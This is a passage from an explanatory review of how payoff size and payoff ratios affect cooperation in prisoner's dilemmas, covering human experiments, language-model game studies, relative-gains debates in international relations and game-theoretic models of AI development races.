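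However, only 14 people played for £2. They played ten rounds in two groups, so members of the same group could influence one another. In the first round, 71% of people cooperated at each stake. The later drop in cooperation might have come from the higher stake or from a bad start in one of the groups.

Multiplying payoffs by five didn't significantly change choices in any of the 12 games in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (Pulford, Colman and Loomes, 2018), which compared two groups of 47 people. Each game had three or four options. However, people playing for the larger amounts were less likely to report that they had aimed only for the highest possible payoff. If the same were true in a prisoner's dilemma, where the highest payoff is T, larger stakes might make defecting a little less tempting.

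Han and colleagues describe the effect of larger stakes on contributions in public goods games as small, and *Economic Games on the Internet* (Amir, Rand and Gal, 2012) found no significant difference in these games between playing for nothing and playing for $1. On the television show *Friend or Foe?*, cooperation varied little across stakes of $200 to $16,000. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied another show, *Golden Balls*, where stakes averaged over $20,000. Cooperation there fell as the stakes rose through the lower half of the range, then levelled off.

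Bargaining experiments haven't settled the matter either. Karagözoğlu and Urhan found that some researchers saw an effect when stakes rose from $1 to $6, while others saw none between $200 and $20,000. They suggest that opposing forces may cancel out. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Higher stakes should encourage generous offers because the proposer loses more if the offer is rejected, but they should also discourage them because being generous costs more.

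According to Han and colleagues, higher payments reduce the variation in people's behaviour more often than they change the average. This is roughly what one would expect if larger stakes reduce noise in a population where some people prefer to cooperate and others to defect.

Most of the controlled experiments involved small sums. In Yamagishi and colleagues' studies, the most anyone could earn from one game was 4,500 yen, or about $37.50. A null result at this level doesn't contradict Rabin's theory, because the most people would give up for fairness might be hundreds or thousands of dollars. Game shows offer such sums, but the contestants are on television and their games are only loosely prisoner's dilemmas.

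### Varying the amount and the ratios separately

None of these prisoner's dilemma experiments varied λ and the payoff ratios independently. Yamagishi and colleagues changed only the amount, so g and l were always 1. Gächter and colleagues changed only the ratios and kept R at 500 in both their simultaneous and sequential games. In the sequential games, second movers cooperated less when they had more to gain from defecting, and more when defecting would hurt the first mover more. But because the scale stayed fixed, we can't tell whether people responded to the ratios or to the amounts. Konovalov and colleagues tested doubled payoffs in one version and a smaller loss from failed cooperation in another, but they never combined the two changes.

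An experiment with four games could separate the theories. The table applies them to a second mover whose partner has cooperated.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Cost of cooperating | β needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600, 500, 200, 90 | 100 | 0.20 |
| All payoffs doubled | 1200, 1000, 400, 180 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Only T raised | 700, 500, 200, 90 | 200 | 0.33 |
| T raised, then all payoffs doubled | 1400, 1000, 400, 180 | 400 | 0.33 |

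If cooperating has a fixed moral value, people should cooperate equally often in the two middle games, because the cost is 200 in both. If people dislike inequality in proportion to the money, doubling the payoffs should make no difference, but raising T alone should reduce cooperation. Each person would have to play only one game, because someone who played several might choose to cooperate where it costs least, which could produce an effect of scale by itself. The stakes would also need to be well above a few dollars, because many people may value having done the right thing at more than that.

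## Do language models respond to payoff ratios or to the size of the numbers?

When researchers multiply every payoff by the same factor, which leaves the ratios unchanged, some language models cooperate more and others less. The few experiments that change the ratios have found more uniform responses, mostly in small or older models.

The question matters because researchers use models as cheap substitutes for human participants, an idea that Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) explored in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Models also increasingly act for people, for example by negotiating contracts or buying goods.

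Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that researchers can't pay a model and that it isn't clear what models "want". Multiplying the payoffs by λ therefore changes only the text a model receives. This is closer to showing people their payoffs in cents instead of dollars than to raising the amount of money they play for.

### One game at ten scales

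Han and colleagues had five commercial models play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, specified ten rounds, and instructed each player to minimise its total penalty. The penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by a factor λ that took one of ten values between 0.01 and 1,000.

Each prompt was in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic and assigned a persona with either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Ten repetitions of every combination produced 10,000 pairs and 200,000 decisions. The table shows the models' cooperation rates at six of the ten scales, and the range of those rates in percentage points.

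| Model | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | Range, all ten scales | Range, λ of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 37% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 46% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 87% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 64% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 24 | 10 |
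| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 82% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 64 | 26 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain ranges this large, which almost never appeared when Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the scale labels. The largest shifts came at low values of λ. For most models, moving between fractions and whole numbers mattered much more than raising λ from 1 to 1,000. People's behaviour seems to change, if at all, when stakes become large relative to their income, so the models are probably not just copying a human response to stakes.

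Averaging across models hides much of the effect because their cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions. The average rate varied by only 15 points, compared with 25 for a typical model.

Grok's results are particularly hard to explain as a response to stakes. Its cooperation fell from 88% to 65% when λ rose from 10 to 100, then rose to 87% at 1,000. The confidence intervals are far too narrow for this to be chance. Grok may be reacting to particular numbers rather than to how much is at stake.

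Most of these differences already appeared in the first round, when the models had received only the instructions and the payoffs. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points, so the effect doesn't depend on how the partner behaved.

### Did the models understand the game?

The table shows how the personas affected cooperation. Each figure is the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus the rate of players told they were selfish, in percentage points.

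| Model | No penalty above 1 (λ of 0.1 or less) | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. This effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger scales, but Grok and Qwen cooperated more when told to be selfish at every scale. The averages in the first table don't show these persona effects. Claude's average cooperation varied by only 8 points, while the effect of its persona changed by 43.

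Han and colleagues suggest that Grok and Qwen may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogator. That could explain why the personas backfired, but not why their effect depends on λ.

Another possibility is that some models treated the penalties as rewards. Defecting brings a penalty of 6 instead of 10 if the other player defects, and 0 instead of 2 if the other cooperates. A selfish player who mistook these penalties for rewards would therefore cooperate to get the higher number. A cooperative player who made the same mistake would defect, because then both players could get 6 instead of 2. This would reverse the persona effect, as in the table. Fractions such as 0.02 might make the mistake more likely because they look less like prison sentences.

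Some evidence supports this explanation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by largely the same team, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese when λ was 0.1. In the 2026 experiment, the Arabic and Chinese prompts mistakenly told the models to maximise their reward. Han and colleagues kept this error so that their prompts would match the published ones. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed its persona at every scale, and its cooperation varied by only 7 points, the least of any model.

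Han and colleagues checked that their software scored the choices correctly, but not that the models understood the game. A simple test would be to ask each model which option carried the lower penalty. If many answered incorrectly at small scales, part of the effect of λ would be on comprehension rather than on willingness to cooperate.

Number formatting could also cause the effect, since models process text in small pieces and may split 0.06 differently from 60. When Han and colleagues wrote the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation changed by about 1 point, compared with about 10 when they raised λ from 0.1 to 1. This makes a simple formatting effect less likely, but they tested only one model and one kind of change. They also did not test a version that described the outcomes in words, such as "the best possible result", which would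 show whether the effect requires numbers.

The effect of λ also varied by language. Grok's cooperation ranged over 86 points in English and 38 in Chinese. Because of the error in the Chinese and Arabic prompts, these differences can't be attributed to language alone.

### Older models and Yamagishi's experiment

Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large with prompts in English and Vietnamese, scaling the payoffs by λ = 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern.

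Polachek and colleagues compared models directly with people by repeating the study in which Yamagishi's students cooperated less as the stake rose from 100 to 400 yen. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.0, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 400 prompts, each containing three games, one for each stake, in one of four orders. They included the payoff table because the models had miscalculated the payoffs in earlier trials.

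None of the models reproduced the decline in cooperation seen in humans. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100. ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, which left little room for cooperation to fall.

The order of the games mattered more than the stake for every model except DeepSeek-R1. The other three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whatever the amounts. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation dropped from around 80% in the first game to between 20% and 30% in the third. A researcher who had shown it the stakes only in rising order might have concluded from this decline that it cooperated less as the stakes rose, as Yamagishi's students did.

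The models had to answer with a single letter, which may have contributed to these order effects. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed only slight ones.

All four models are now obsolete. Polachek and colleagues had already published results for three of them in December 2024. Their study is still a good warning about order effects, but it provides little evidence about current models. Han and colleagues tested much newer models, although most are small, cheap versions rather than the strongest their developers offer.

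### What happens when the ratios change?

Huynh and colleagues also had groups of three models play a public goods game, in which the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing them equally. Raising the multiplier changes the payoff ratios, and the K-index rises from 0.07 to 0.60 and then 0.97. All three models contributed more as the multiplier rose, in both languages, whereas the direction of the effect had varied among the same models when only λ changed. But each average came from ten games at most, and with a multiplier of 2.9, a player loses almost nothing by contributing.

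*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) varied the payoff ratios in two-player games by changing T and S while keeping R at 10 and P at 5. It compared three small open models with more than 500 people who had played the same 121 games. Llama, the model closest to the human data, cooperated less as T rose and more as S rose. Its cooperation rates correlated with the human rates at 0.89.

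Llama's match with the human data is less impressive than it sounds. Only 25 of the 121 games were prisoner's dilemmas, and in many of the others cooperating was simply the better choice. The predictions of standard game theory, which assumes selfish players, already correlated at 0.78 with the human data. Llama also matched people only after a lot of work on the method. It answered almost at random when asked for just a label. The final version guided it through the reasoning step by step and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors.

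*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The versions' names are misleading, because the "mild" one (payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, K-index 0.25) is less favourable to cooperation than the "harsh" one (payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, K-index 0.29). The headline cooperation rates don't separate the four versions, but researchers could compare them using the public data.

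None of these experiments varied both λ and the ratios in the same game, so they can't show which affects a model's choices more. An experiment that varied both would be cheap, since Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including failed runs.

### Can a model stand in for a person or a company?

A model's response to payoffs is currently weak evidence of how people would respond. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with people over 100 rounds. In one version of the experiment, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

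A model whose average cooperation rate matches people's may still behave differently from them within a game. In Han and colleagues' data, all five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. People sustain cooperation in repeated games largely through reciprocity, so a model that reciprocates little could respond to a change in payoffs for different reasons than people do.

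Results for one model may not apply to its successor either. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. A payoff effect measured on an older model could disappear in a newer one, if only because cooperation is already too rare to fall much further.

The setting matters just as much. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), all eight modern models defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot dilemma. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, which cooperated 42% and 71% of the time in Han and colleagues' repeated game. Most of the eight switched to full cooperation once the prompt described the other player as at least 60% to 80% similar to them. Perrault and Wilder likewise found that reframing a task or suggesting a different role could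 change models' behaviour dramatically, and they expect any one set of results to be a poor guide to new settings.

These experiments tell us even less about companies than about individual people. A company can lose real money and must answer to investors and regulators, and its managers know how its rivals behaved last year. None of this applies to a model given four numbers in a prompt, so its choices are not evidence of what a board of directors would do.

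The experiments are more relevant when a company lets a model make the decision. Losses of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000 are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 when written in millions, and 20, 60 and 100 when written in thousands. Han and colleagues used both sets of numbers in their game, and Grok cooperated 27% of the time with the first (λ = 0.01) and 88% with the second (λ = 10). Their prompts didn't mention dollars, so the difference might be smaller in a real negotiation. A company could check by giving the model the same decision in both units.

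## What changes when a player cares about being ahead of its rival?

A player who wants to be ahead of its rival gets more out of defecting and less out of mutual cooperation, so the same payoffs favour cooperation less. A simple preference for being ahead doesn't make the absolute size of the payoffs matter, but size can matter when a lead brings other benefits, such as the ability to attack the other side or a fixed prize for coming first.

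### Two meanings of "relative gains"

The ratios discussed so far compare a player's own payoffs with each other. Calculating g, for example, requires only that player's T, R and P. By contrast, researchers in international relations use "relative gains" to mean how much one state gains compared with another.

These two comparisons can change separately. In a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, raising R from 3 to 4 lowers g from 1 to 0.33, but two cooperators still tie and a defector still finishes 5 points ahead of a cooperator. Doubling only the rival's payoffs would leave the player's g and l unchanged, but the player would finish 3 points behind whenever both cooperated.

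The denominator of the K-index, (R − P)/(T − S), is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs. In a symmetric game, it is also the amount by which a defector outscores a cooperator.

### Putting the rival's payoff into the table

Suppose a player values each outcome at its own payoff minus w times its rival's. If w is 0, the player is indifferent to the rival, and if w is 1, it cares only about the lead. The four payoffs become T − wS, (1 − w)R, (1 − w)P and S − wT, and the three incentives become:

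- Gain from defecting: (T − R) + w(R − S)
- Loss from being exploited: (P − S) + w(T − P)
- Gain from mutual cooperation: (1 − w)(R − P)

For a player who wants to be ahead, defecting against a cooperator adds w(R − S) to utility because it lowers the rival's payoff from R to S. Cooperating with a defector subtracts w(T − P) because it raises the rival's payoff from P to T. Mutual cooperation helps both players, so the rival's gain cancels part of the player's own.

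Dividing the first two incentives by the third gives the new normalised measures:

- New g = [(T − R) + w(R − S)] / [(1 − w)(R − P)]
- New l = [(P − S) + w(T − P)] / [(1 − w)(R − P)]
- New K = K(1 − w)/(1 + w)

The formula for K is short because the gap between the best and worst payoffs grows from T − S to (1 + w)(T − S), while the gain from mutual cooperation is multiplied by 1 − w. The table applies the formulas to the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last two columns give the continuation probabilities needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium and to be risk dominant, assuming both players have the same w.

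| w | Payoffs as the player values them | g | l | K | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 5, 2.25, 0.75, −1.25 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 5, 1.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 5, 0.75, 0.25, −3.75 | 8.50 | 8.00 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 5, 0, 0, −5 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 | None | None |

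With a w of 0.5, the game has to last 4.5 rounds on average for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with two rounds for players who are indifferent to each other's payoffs. With a w of 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both ties, so players gain nothing by cooperating and no threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation.

Better payoffs can only partly make up for a desire to be ahead. K is always below 1 in a prisoner's dilemma, so the new K is always below (1 − w)/(1 + w). If w is 0.5, that limit is one third, and cooperation can be risk dominant only if the chance of another round is above two thirds, however large R is.

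Multiplying every payoff by λ still changes nothing, because R − S and T − P grow by the same factor as the other differences and λ cancels from all three formulas. A player who would give up $1 to finish $5 ahead would also give up $1,000 to finish $5,000 ahead.

In ordinary repeated games the equilibrium threshold doesn't depend on S, but it does when a player wants to be ahead, because a lower S makes exploiting the opponent more attractive. Lowering S from 0 to −3 leaves the threshold at 0.5 when w is 0 but raises it from 0.78 to 0.83 when w is 0.5.

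Laboratory participants often seem to have a negative w, as most second movers did in Baader and colleagues' experiment. When w is −0.25, the same game has g = 0.5, l = 0 and K = 0.67. So cooperation between rivals may be harder than experiments with anonymous strangers suggest.

### How much do states care about relative gains?

In the 1980s, several political scientists used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that states can cooperate without a world government to enforce their agreements. They mostly assumed that each state cares about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood realism, the school of thought that puts conflict and insecurity at the centre of international politics. Grieco argued that a state's security depends on its power compared with that of others, so it will turn down a profitable agreement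 if it expects its partner to profit more.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula Grieco used for this idea:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two payoffs. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies.

This formula is the same as the one above in different units. Rearranging gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, and dividing by 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W, so w equals k/(1 + k). When k is 1, w is 0.5, and w approaches 1 only as k goes to infinity. The K-index becomes K/(1 + 2k).

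Lieshout objects that the formula doesn't match Grieco's description of how states behave. Suppose an agreement gives a state 25 units and its partner 60. According to the description, the state should refuse because its partner gains 35 more. But if k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 under the formula, so the state should accept. It would refuse only if k were above about 0.71. Lieshout concludes that the formula is inadequate, but the example may be a better argument against the description, because a state that refused every agreement in which its partner gained slightly more would have to value its own gain at practically nothing.

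Lieshout's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that whether a state accepts an agreement should also depend on what happens if it refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more, and a state that is better off on its own will refuse an agreement even if it would gain more than its partner.

There is also a problem with the word "defensive". Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they mainly want to stop others from getting ahead of them. But the formula rewards a state for being ahead exactly as much as it punishes it for being behind. Suppose instead that a state subtracts k for every unit it is behind and gets no extra satisfaction from a lead. In a symmetric game, only the value of S changes, because that is the only outcome that leaves the state behind. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a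 k of 1, the two assumptions give quite different games:

| What the player cares about | g | l | K | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own payoff | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Its own payoff and not being behind | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Its own payoff and the gap in either direction | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

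Fear of falling behind increases only the loss from being exploited. Two states with this fear can sustain cooperation at the same δ as before, but they need more confidence in each other. Inspections or early warning could help them a lot, but would help less with states that also want a lead, since those states would be tempted to defect even if they were sure the other side would cooperate.

Tit-for-tat should also suit a state that fears falling behind better than one that wants to win. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can at best tie with its opponent. It also never finishes more than T − S behind, because each time the opponent exploits it, it defects until the opponent cooperates again. In the example, that is at most 5 points, however long the game lasts.

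### Do relative gains matter less with more players?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states but argued that this effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose two states sign an agreement that gives each of them 10, and every state values its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. If these are the only two states, the agreement is worth nothing to either. With three states in total, it is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to each signatory, and with six, it is worth 10 − 2 = 8. In the three-state case, the state left out is 10 worse off even though its own payoff hasn't changed, so the desire to keep up can also give states a reason to cooperate.

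This calculation depends on at least one state being left out of the agreement. If all six states sign and each gains 10, everyone's relative gain is zero, just as with two states. The calculation also assumes that a state compares itself with all the others equally. If a state worries about only one rival, an agreement with that rival is still worth nothing, however many other states exist. Snidal accepted that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states dominate the system.

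Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less if the original game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 4 each, a lone defector gets 3, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Players who care only about their own payoffs have no reason to exploit a cooperator. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when w exceeds 0.25, so mutual cooperation remains stable if players care only mildly about being ahead.

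Adding players doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier overall, since larger groups cooperated much less in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment. Adding states may therefore weaken the concern for relative gains but make it harder to trust that all of them will keep an agreement.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

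### When a lead is useful

Powell offered a different explanation in a 1991 article. States that care only about their own payoffs might still worry about relative gains, because a state that gets ahead could use its advantage to attack. On this view, the concern comes from the situation and should fade when a state would lose more than it gained by using force.

For example, suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, but a state that exploits a cooperator becomes strong enough to attack it and take 3 more points, losing 1 point in the war. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 7, and being exploited is worth −3. g rises from 1 to 2, l rises from 0.5 to 2, and K falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A researcher who saw only K might conclude that the states had a w of one third, although neither cares about the other's payoff. If the attacker would lose 4 points in the war, attacking would leave it worse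 off, and the original dilemma returns.

In this version, the size of the payoffs can matter. If all four payoffs and the amount an attacker can take double while the cost of war stays at 4 points, an attack now brings in 6 points and becomes worthwhile. K falls from 0.4 to 0.22, even though the payoffs from cooperating and defecting keep the same ratios. λ cancels only if the cost of war grows in proportion to everything else.

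The two explanations also imply different policies. Making war more damaging might change how governments see a trade agreement if they fear what a stronger rival could do, but it won't if they simply like being ahead. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. For example, a government might worry that a richer partner will drive a harder bargain in the next round of trade talks, even if war between them is unthinkable.

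*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that draws on Powell's work, points out that a basic repeated game can't refute the realists. The game can show that cooperation benefits a state in the long run under a given set of payoffs, but realists can reply that those payoffs should already include what a state loses when its rival gains.

### Experiments with scores and prizes

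In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it's hard to tell whether people defect to earn more or to beat the other player, because defecting does both. In *Reward level and game playing behavior*, McClintock and McNeel (1966) used a modified game, the maximising difference game, that separates these motives. In a typical version, two cooperators get 6 each, a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, and two defectors get nothing. Defecting never earns a player more, so it can only put them ahead or stop the other from getting ahead.

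Even a small w makes defecting attractive in this game. A player who is sure the other will cooperate will defect if w is above 1/6, or about 0.17. If the player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the threshold falls to 0.09. Defecting therefore shows that a player cares about the other's score, but not whether the player wants to win or is afraid of losing.

Players may also care about the score partly because it makes a dull task more interesting. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy*, a 1972 experiment, tested four combinations of rewards in this type of game. In one group, people playing for points cooperated more when their partner was playing for money. Perhaps they didn't mind beating someone at points but were less willing to cost someone real money. In a second group, people reciprocated their partner's behaviour only when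 they themselves were playing for money. The study also describes an earlier experiment by Gallo in which pairs cooperated more for money than for imaginary points.

If people care less about winning when the rewards are real, w isn't a fixed trait, and the formulas above can't use the same w at every stake. But comparing points with money doesn't show whether w changes between $1 and $100.

According to *The Sharing Game*, Messick and McClintock found in 1968 no significant difference in competitiveness between participants who saw only their own running total and those who also saw the other player's. This is only weak evidence that comparison doesn't matter. Players who know the payoff table and see the result of each round can work out the other's score themselves, so the display may have told them little new.

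Mutz and Kim (2017) used a survey to study a similar question about countries in *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*. They told Americans about a trade policy that would create jobs in the United States, keeping the American gain the same but varying whether the other country gained or lost jobs. On average, the other country's outcome didn't affect support for the policy. But people who favoured hierarchy between groups, or who thought one country's job gains came at another's expense, were less supportive when both countries gained. The average could also hide opposing reactions, since some people may want their country to come out ahead while others don't want to put foreigners out of work.

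Experimenters can also make players care about rank by paying them for it. *Group loyalty, communication, and trust in a mixed-motive game* describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment with patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston. In one condition, the person with the most points received $2 on top of their winnings. Another condition rewarded the group.

A fixed prize like this works differently from a constant w. Suppose two people play once for 5, 3, 1 and 0 cents, with $2 for the winner and $1 each if they tie. Including the prize, the payoffs are 205, 103, 101 and 0 cents, and K is only 0.01. If the original payoffs are in dollars instead of cents and the prize stays at $2, the totals are $7, $4, $2 and $0, and K is 0.29. Multiplying the ordinary payoffs by 100 makes the game much more favourable to cooperation because the prize is then smaller relative to them. In the war example,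 larger payoffs had the opposite effect because they made an attack worth its fixed cost. For rivals competing for a single large prize, as in some models of AI races, the effect of raising the other payoffs therefore depends on whether the prize grows with them.

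## What do models of AI races assume about prizes, losses and shared danger?

People who call the stakes of AI development high usually mean that the first company or country to build a very capable AI might gain enormous wealth or power, that its rivals might never catch up, and that an AI nobody can control might harm everyone. These stakes can grow separately, and when only one grows, the payoff ratios change. In most published models, the outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with winning. The absolute size of the stakes matters only if something else, such as the cost of taking part, doesn't grow with them.

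### One prize and one catastrophe

The following example is invented for illustration and doesn't come from any published model. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race for a prize worth V. If both pause, they split it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning it. If only one races, it wins with a probability of 0.9. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and costs each side D. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.05 if one side races and 0.10 if both do. The four payoffs are:

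- T = 0.95 × 0.9 × V − 0.05 × D
- R = 0.5 × V
- P = 0.90 × 0.5 × V − 0.10 × D
- S = 0.95 × 0.1 × V − 0.05 × D

| V and D | T | R | P | S | g | l | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, D = 100 | 80.5 | 50 | 35 | 4.5 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.20 |
| Both times ten | 805 | 500 | 350 | 45 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.20 |
| Only V doubled | 166 | 100 | 80 | 14 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.13 |
| Only D doubled | 75.5 | 50 | 25 | −0.5 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.33 |

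Raising the stakes affects g and l differently depending on which stakes rise. Multiplying both the prize and the catastrophe by ten leaves every ratio unchanged. Doubling only the prize makes the game less favourable to cooperation, because the gain from defecting rises from 30.5 to 66 while the gain from mutual cooperation rises only from 15 to 20. Doubling only the catastrophe makes the game more favourable to cooperation.

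In this example, the gain from defecting and the loss from being exploited are both 0.355V − 0.05D. Both reach zero when D is 7.1 times V, which is 710 if the prize is 100. Above that, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This threshold is proportional to the prize, so a prize of 1,000 would raise it to 7,100.

### How much does a small lead matter?

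Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability one minus that team's safety level. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.9 scores −0.1. It loses to a less capable team, with a capability of 0.6, that chooses a safety level of only 0.6 and so scores 0. The winner's AI then has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

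In the model, the payoff ratio that matters is called "enmity". A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 minus the enmity to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity is therefore the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, and multiplying all three payoffs by the same number doesn't change it. It resembles the relative-standing weight w, since a team that dislikes a rival values the rival's success less.

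In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in winning the race. They also found, surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other.

In that model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) add luck and vary how "decisive" a lead is. In a common formula for such contests, a team that leads by a gap of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and almost 100% if m is 100. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by more.

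In the invented example, if a lone racer won with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9 and all prizes and losses stayed the same, g and l would fall from 2.03 to 0.13. Pausing would then become the better choice once D exceeded 140, rather than 710.

How decisive small leads are also affects whether it is dangerous for teams to learn how far apart they are. According to an earlier draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut more corners when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are very decisive. In the draft, the race also becomes more dangerous if the losing team's AI can cause harm too, because losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners and because each team can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its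 own.

These models take the value of winning as given. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead would last. In simulations of two competing economies, the follower sometimes catches up by copying and investing. In others, the gap keeps widening because the leader uses its AI to improve the next AI or reinvests its profits in more hardware. Reinvestment could therefore make a lead permanent even without AI that improves itself.

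If leads last, T is higher and S is lower, but R hardly changes when both sides advance together, so durability changes the payoff ratios and not just their scale. Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control, so it can help to estimate V but not D.

### Why race if you expect to lose?

When the other side races, a player can prefer racing to pausing even when either choice leaves it worse off than if nobody had built the technology. Suppose D is 500 in the invented example and V is still 100. Then T is 60.5, R is 50, P is −5 and S is −15.5. If both sides race, each expects to lose 5, but a side that pauses while the other races expects to lose 15.5. The same thing happens whenever D is between 450 and 710.

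Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found this pattern in a model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Companies can expect to profit from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

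The critical market size also determines what happens when each company gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe once it arrives can rise or fall. In a market with few companies, extra resources may make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power in such a market would therefore slow development but could make AGI less safe.

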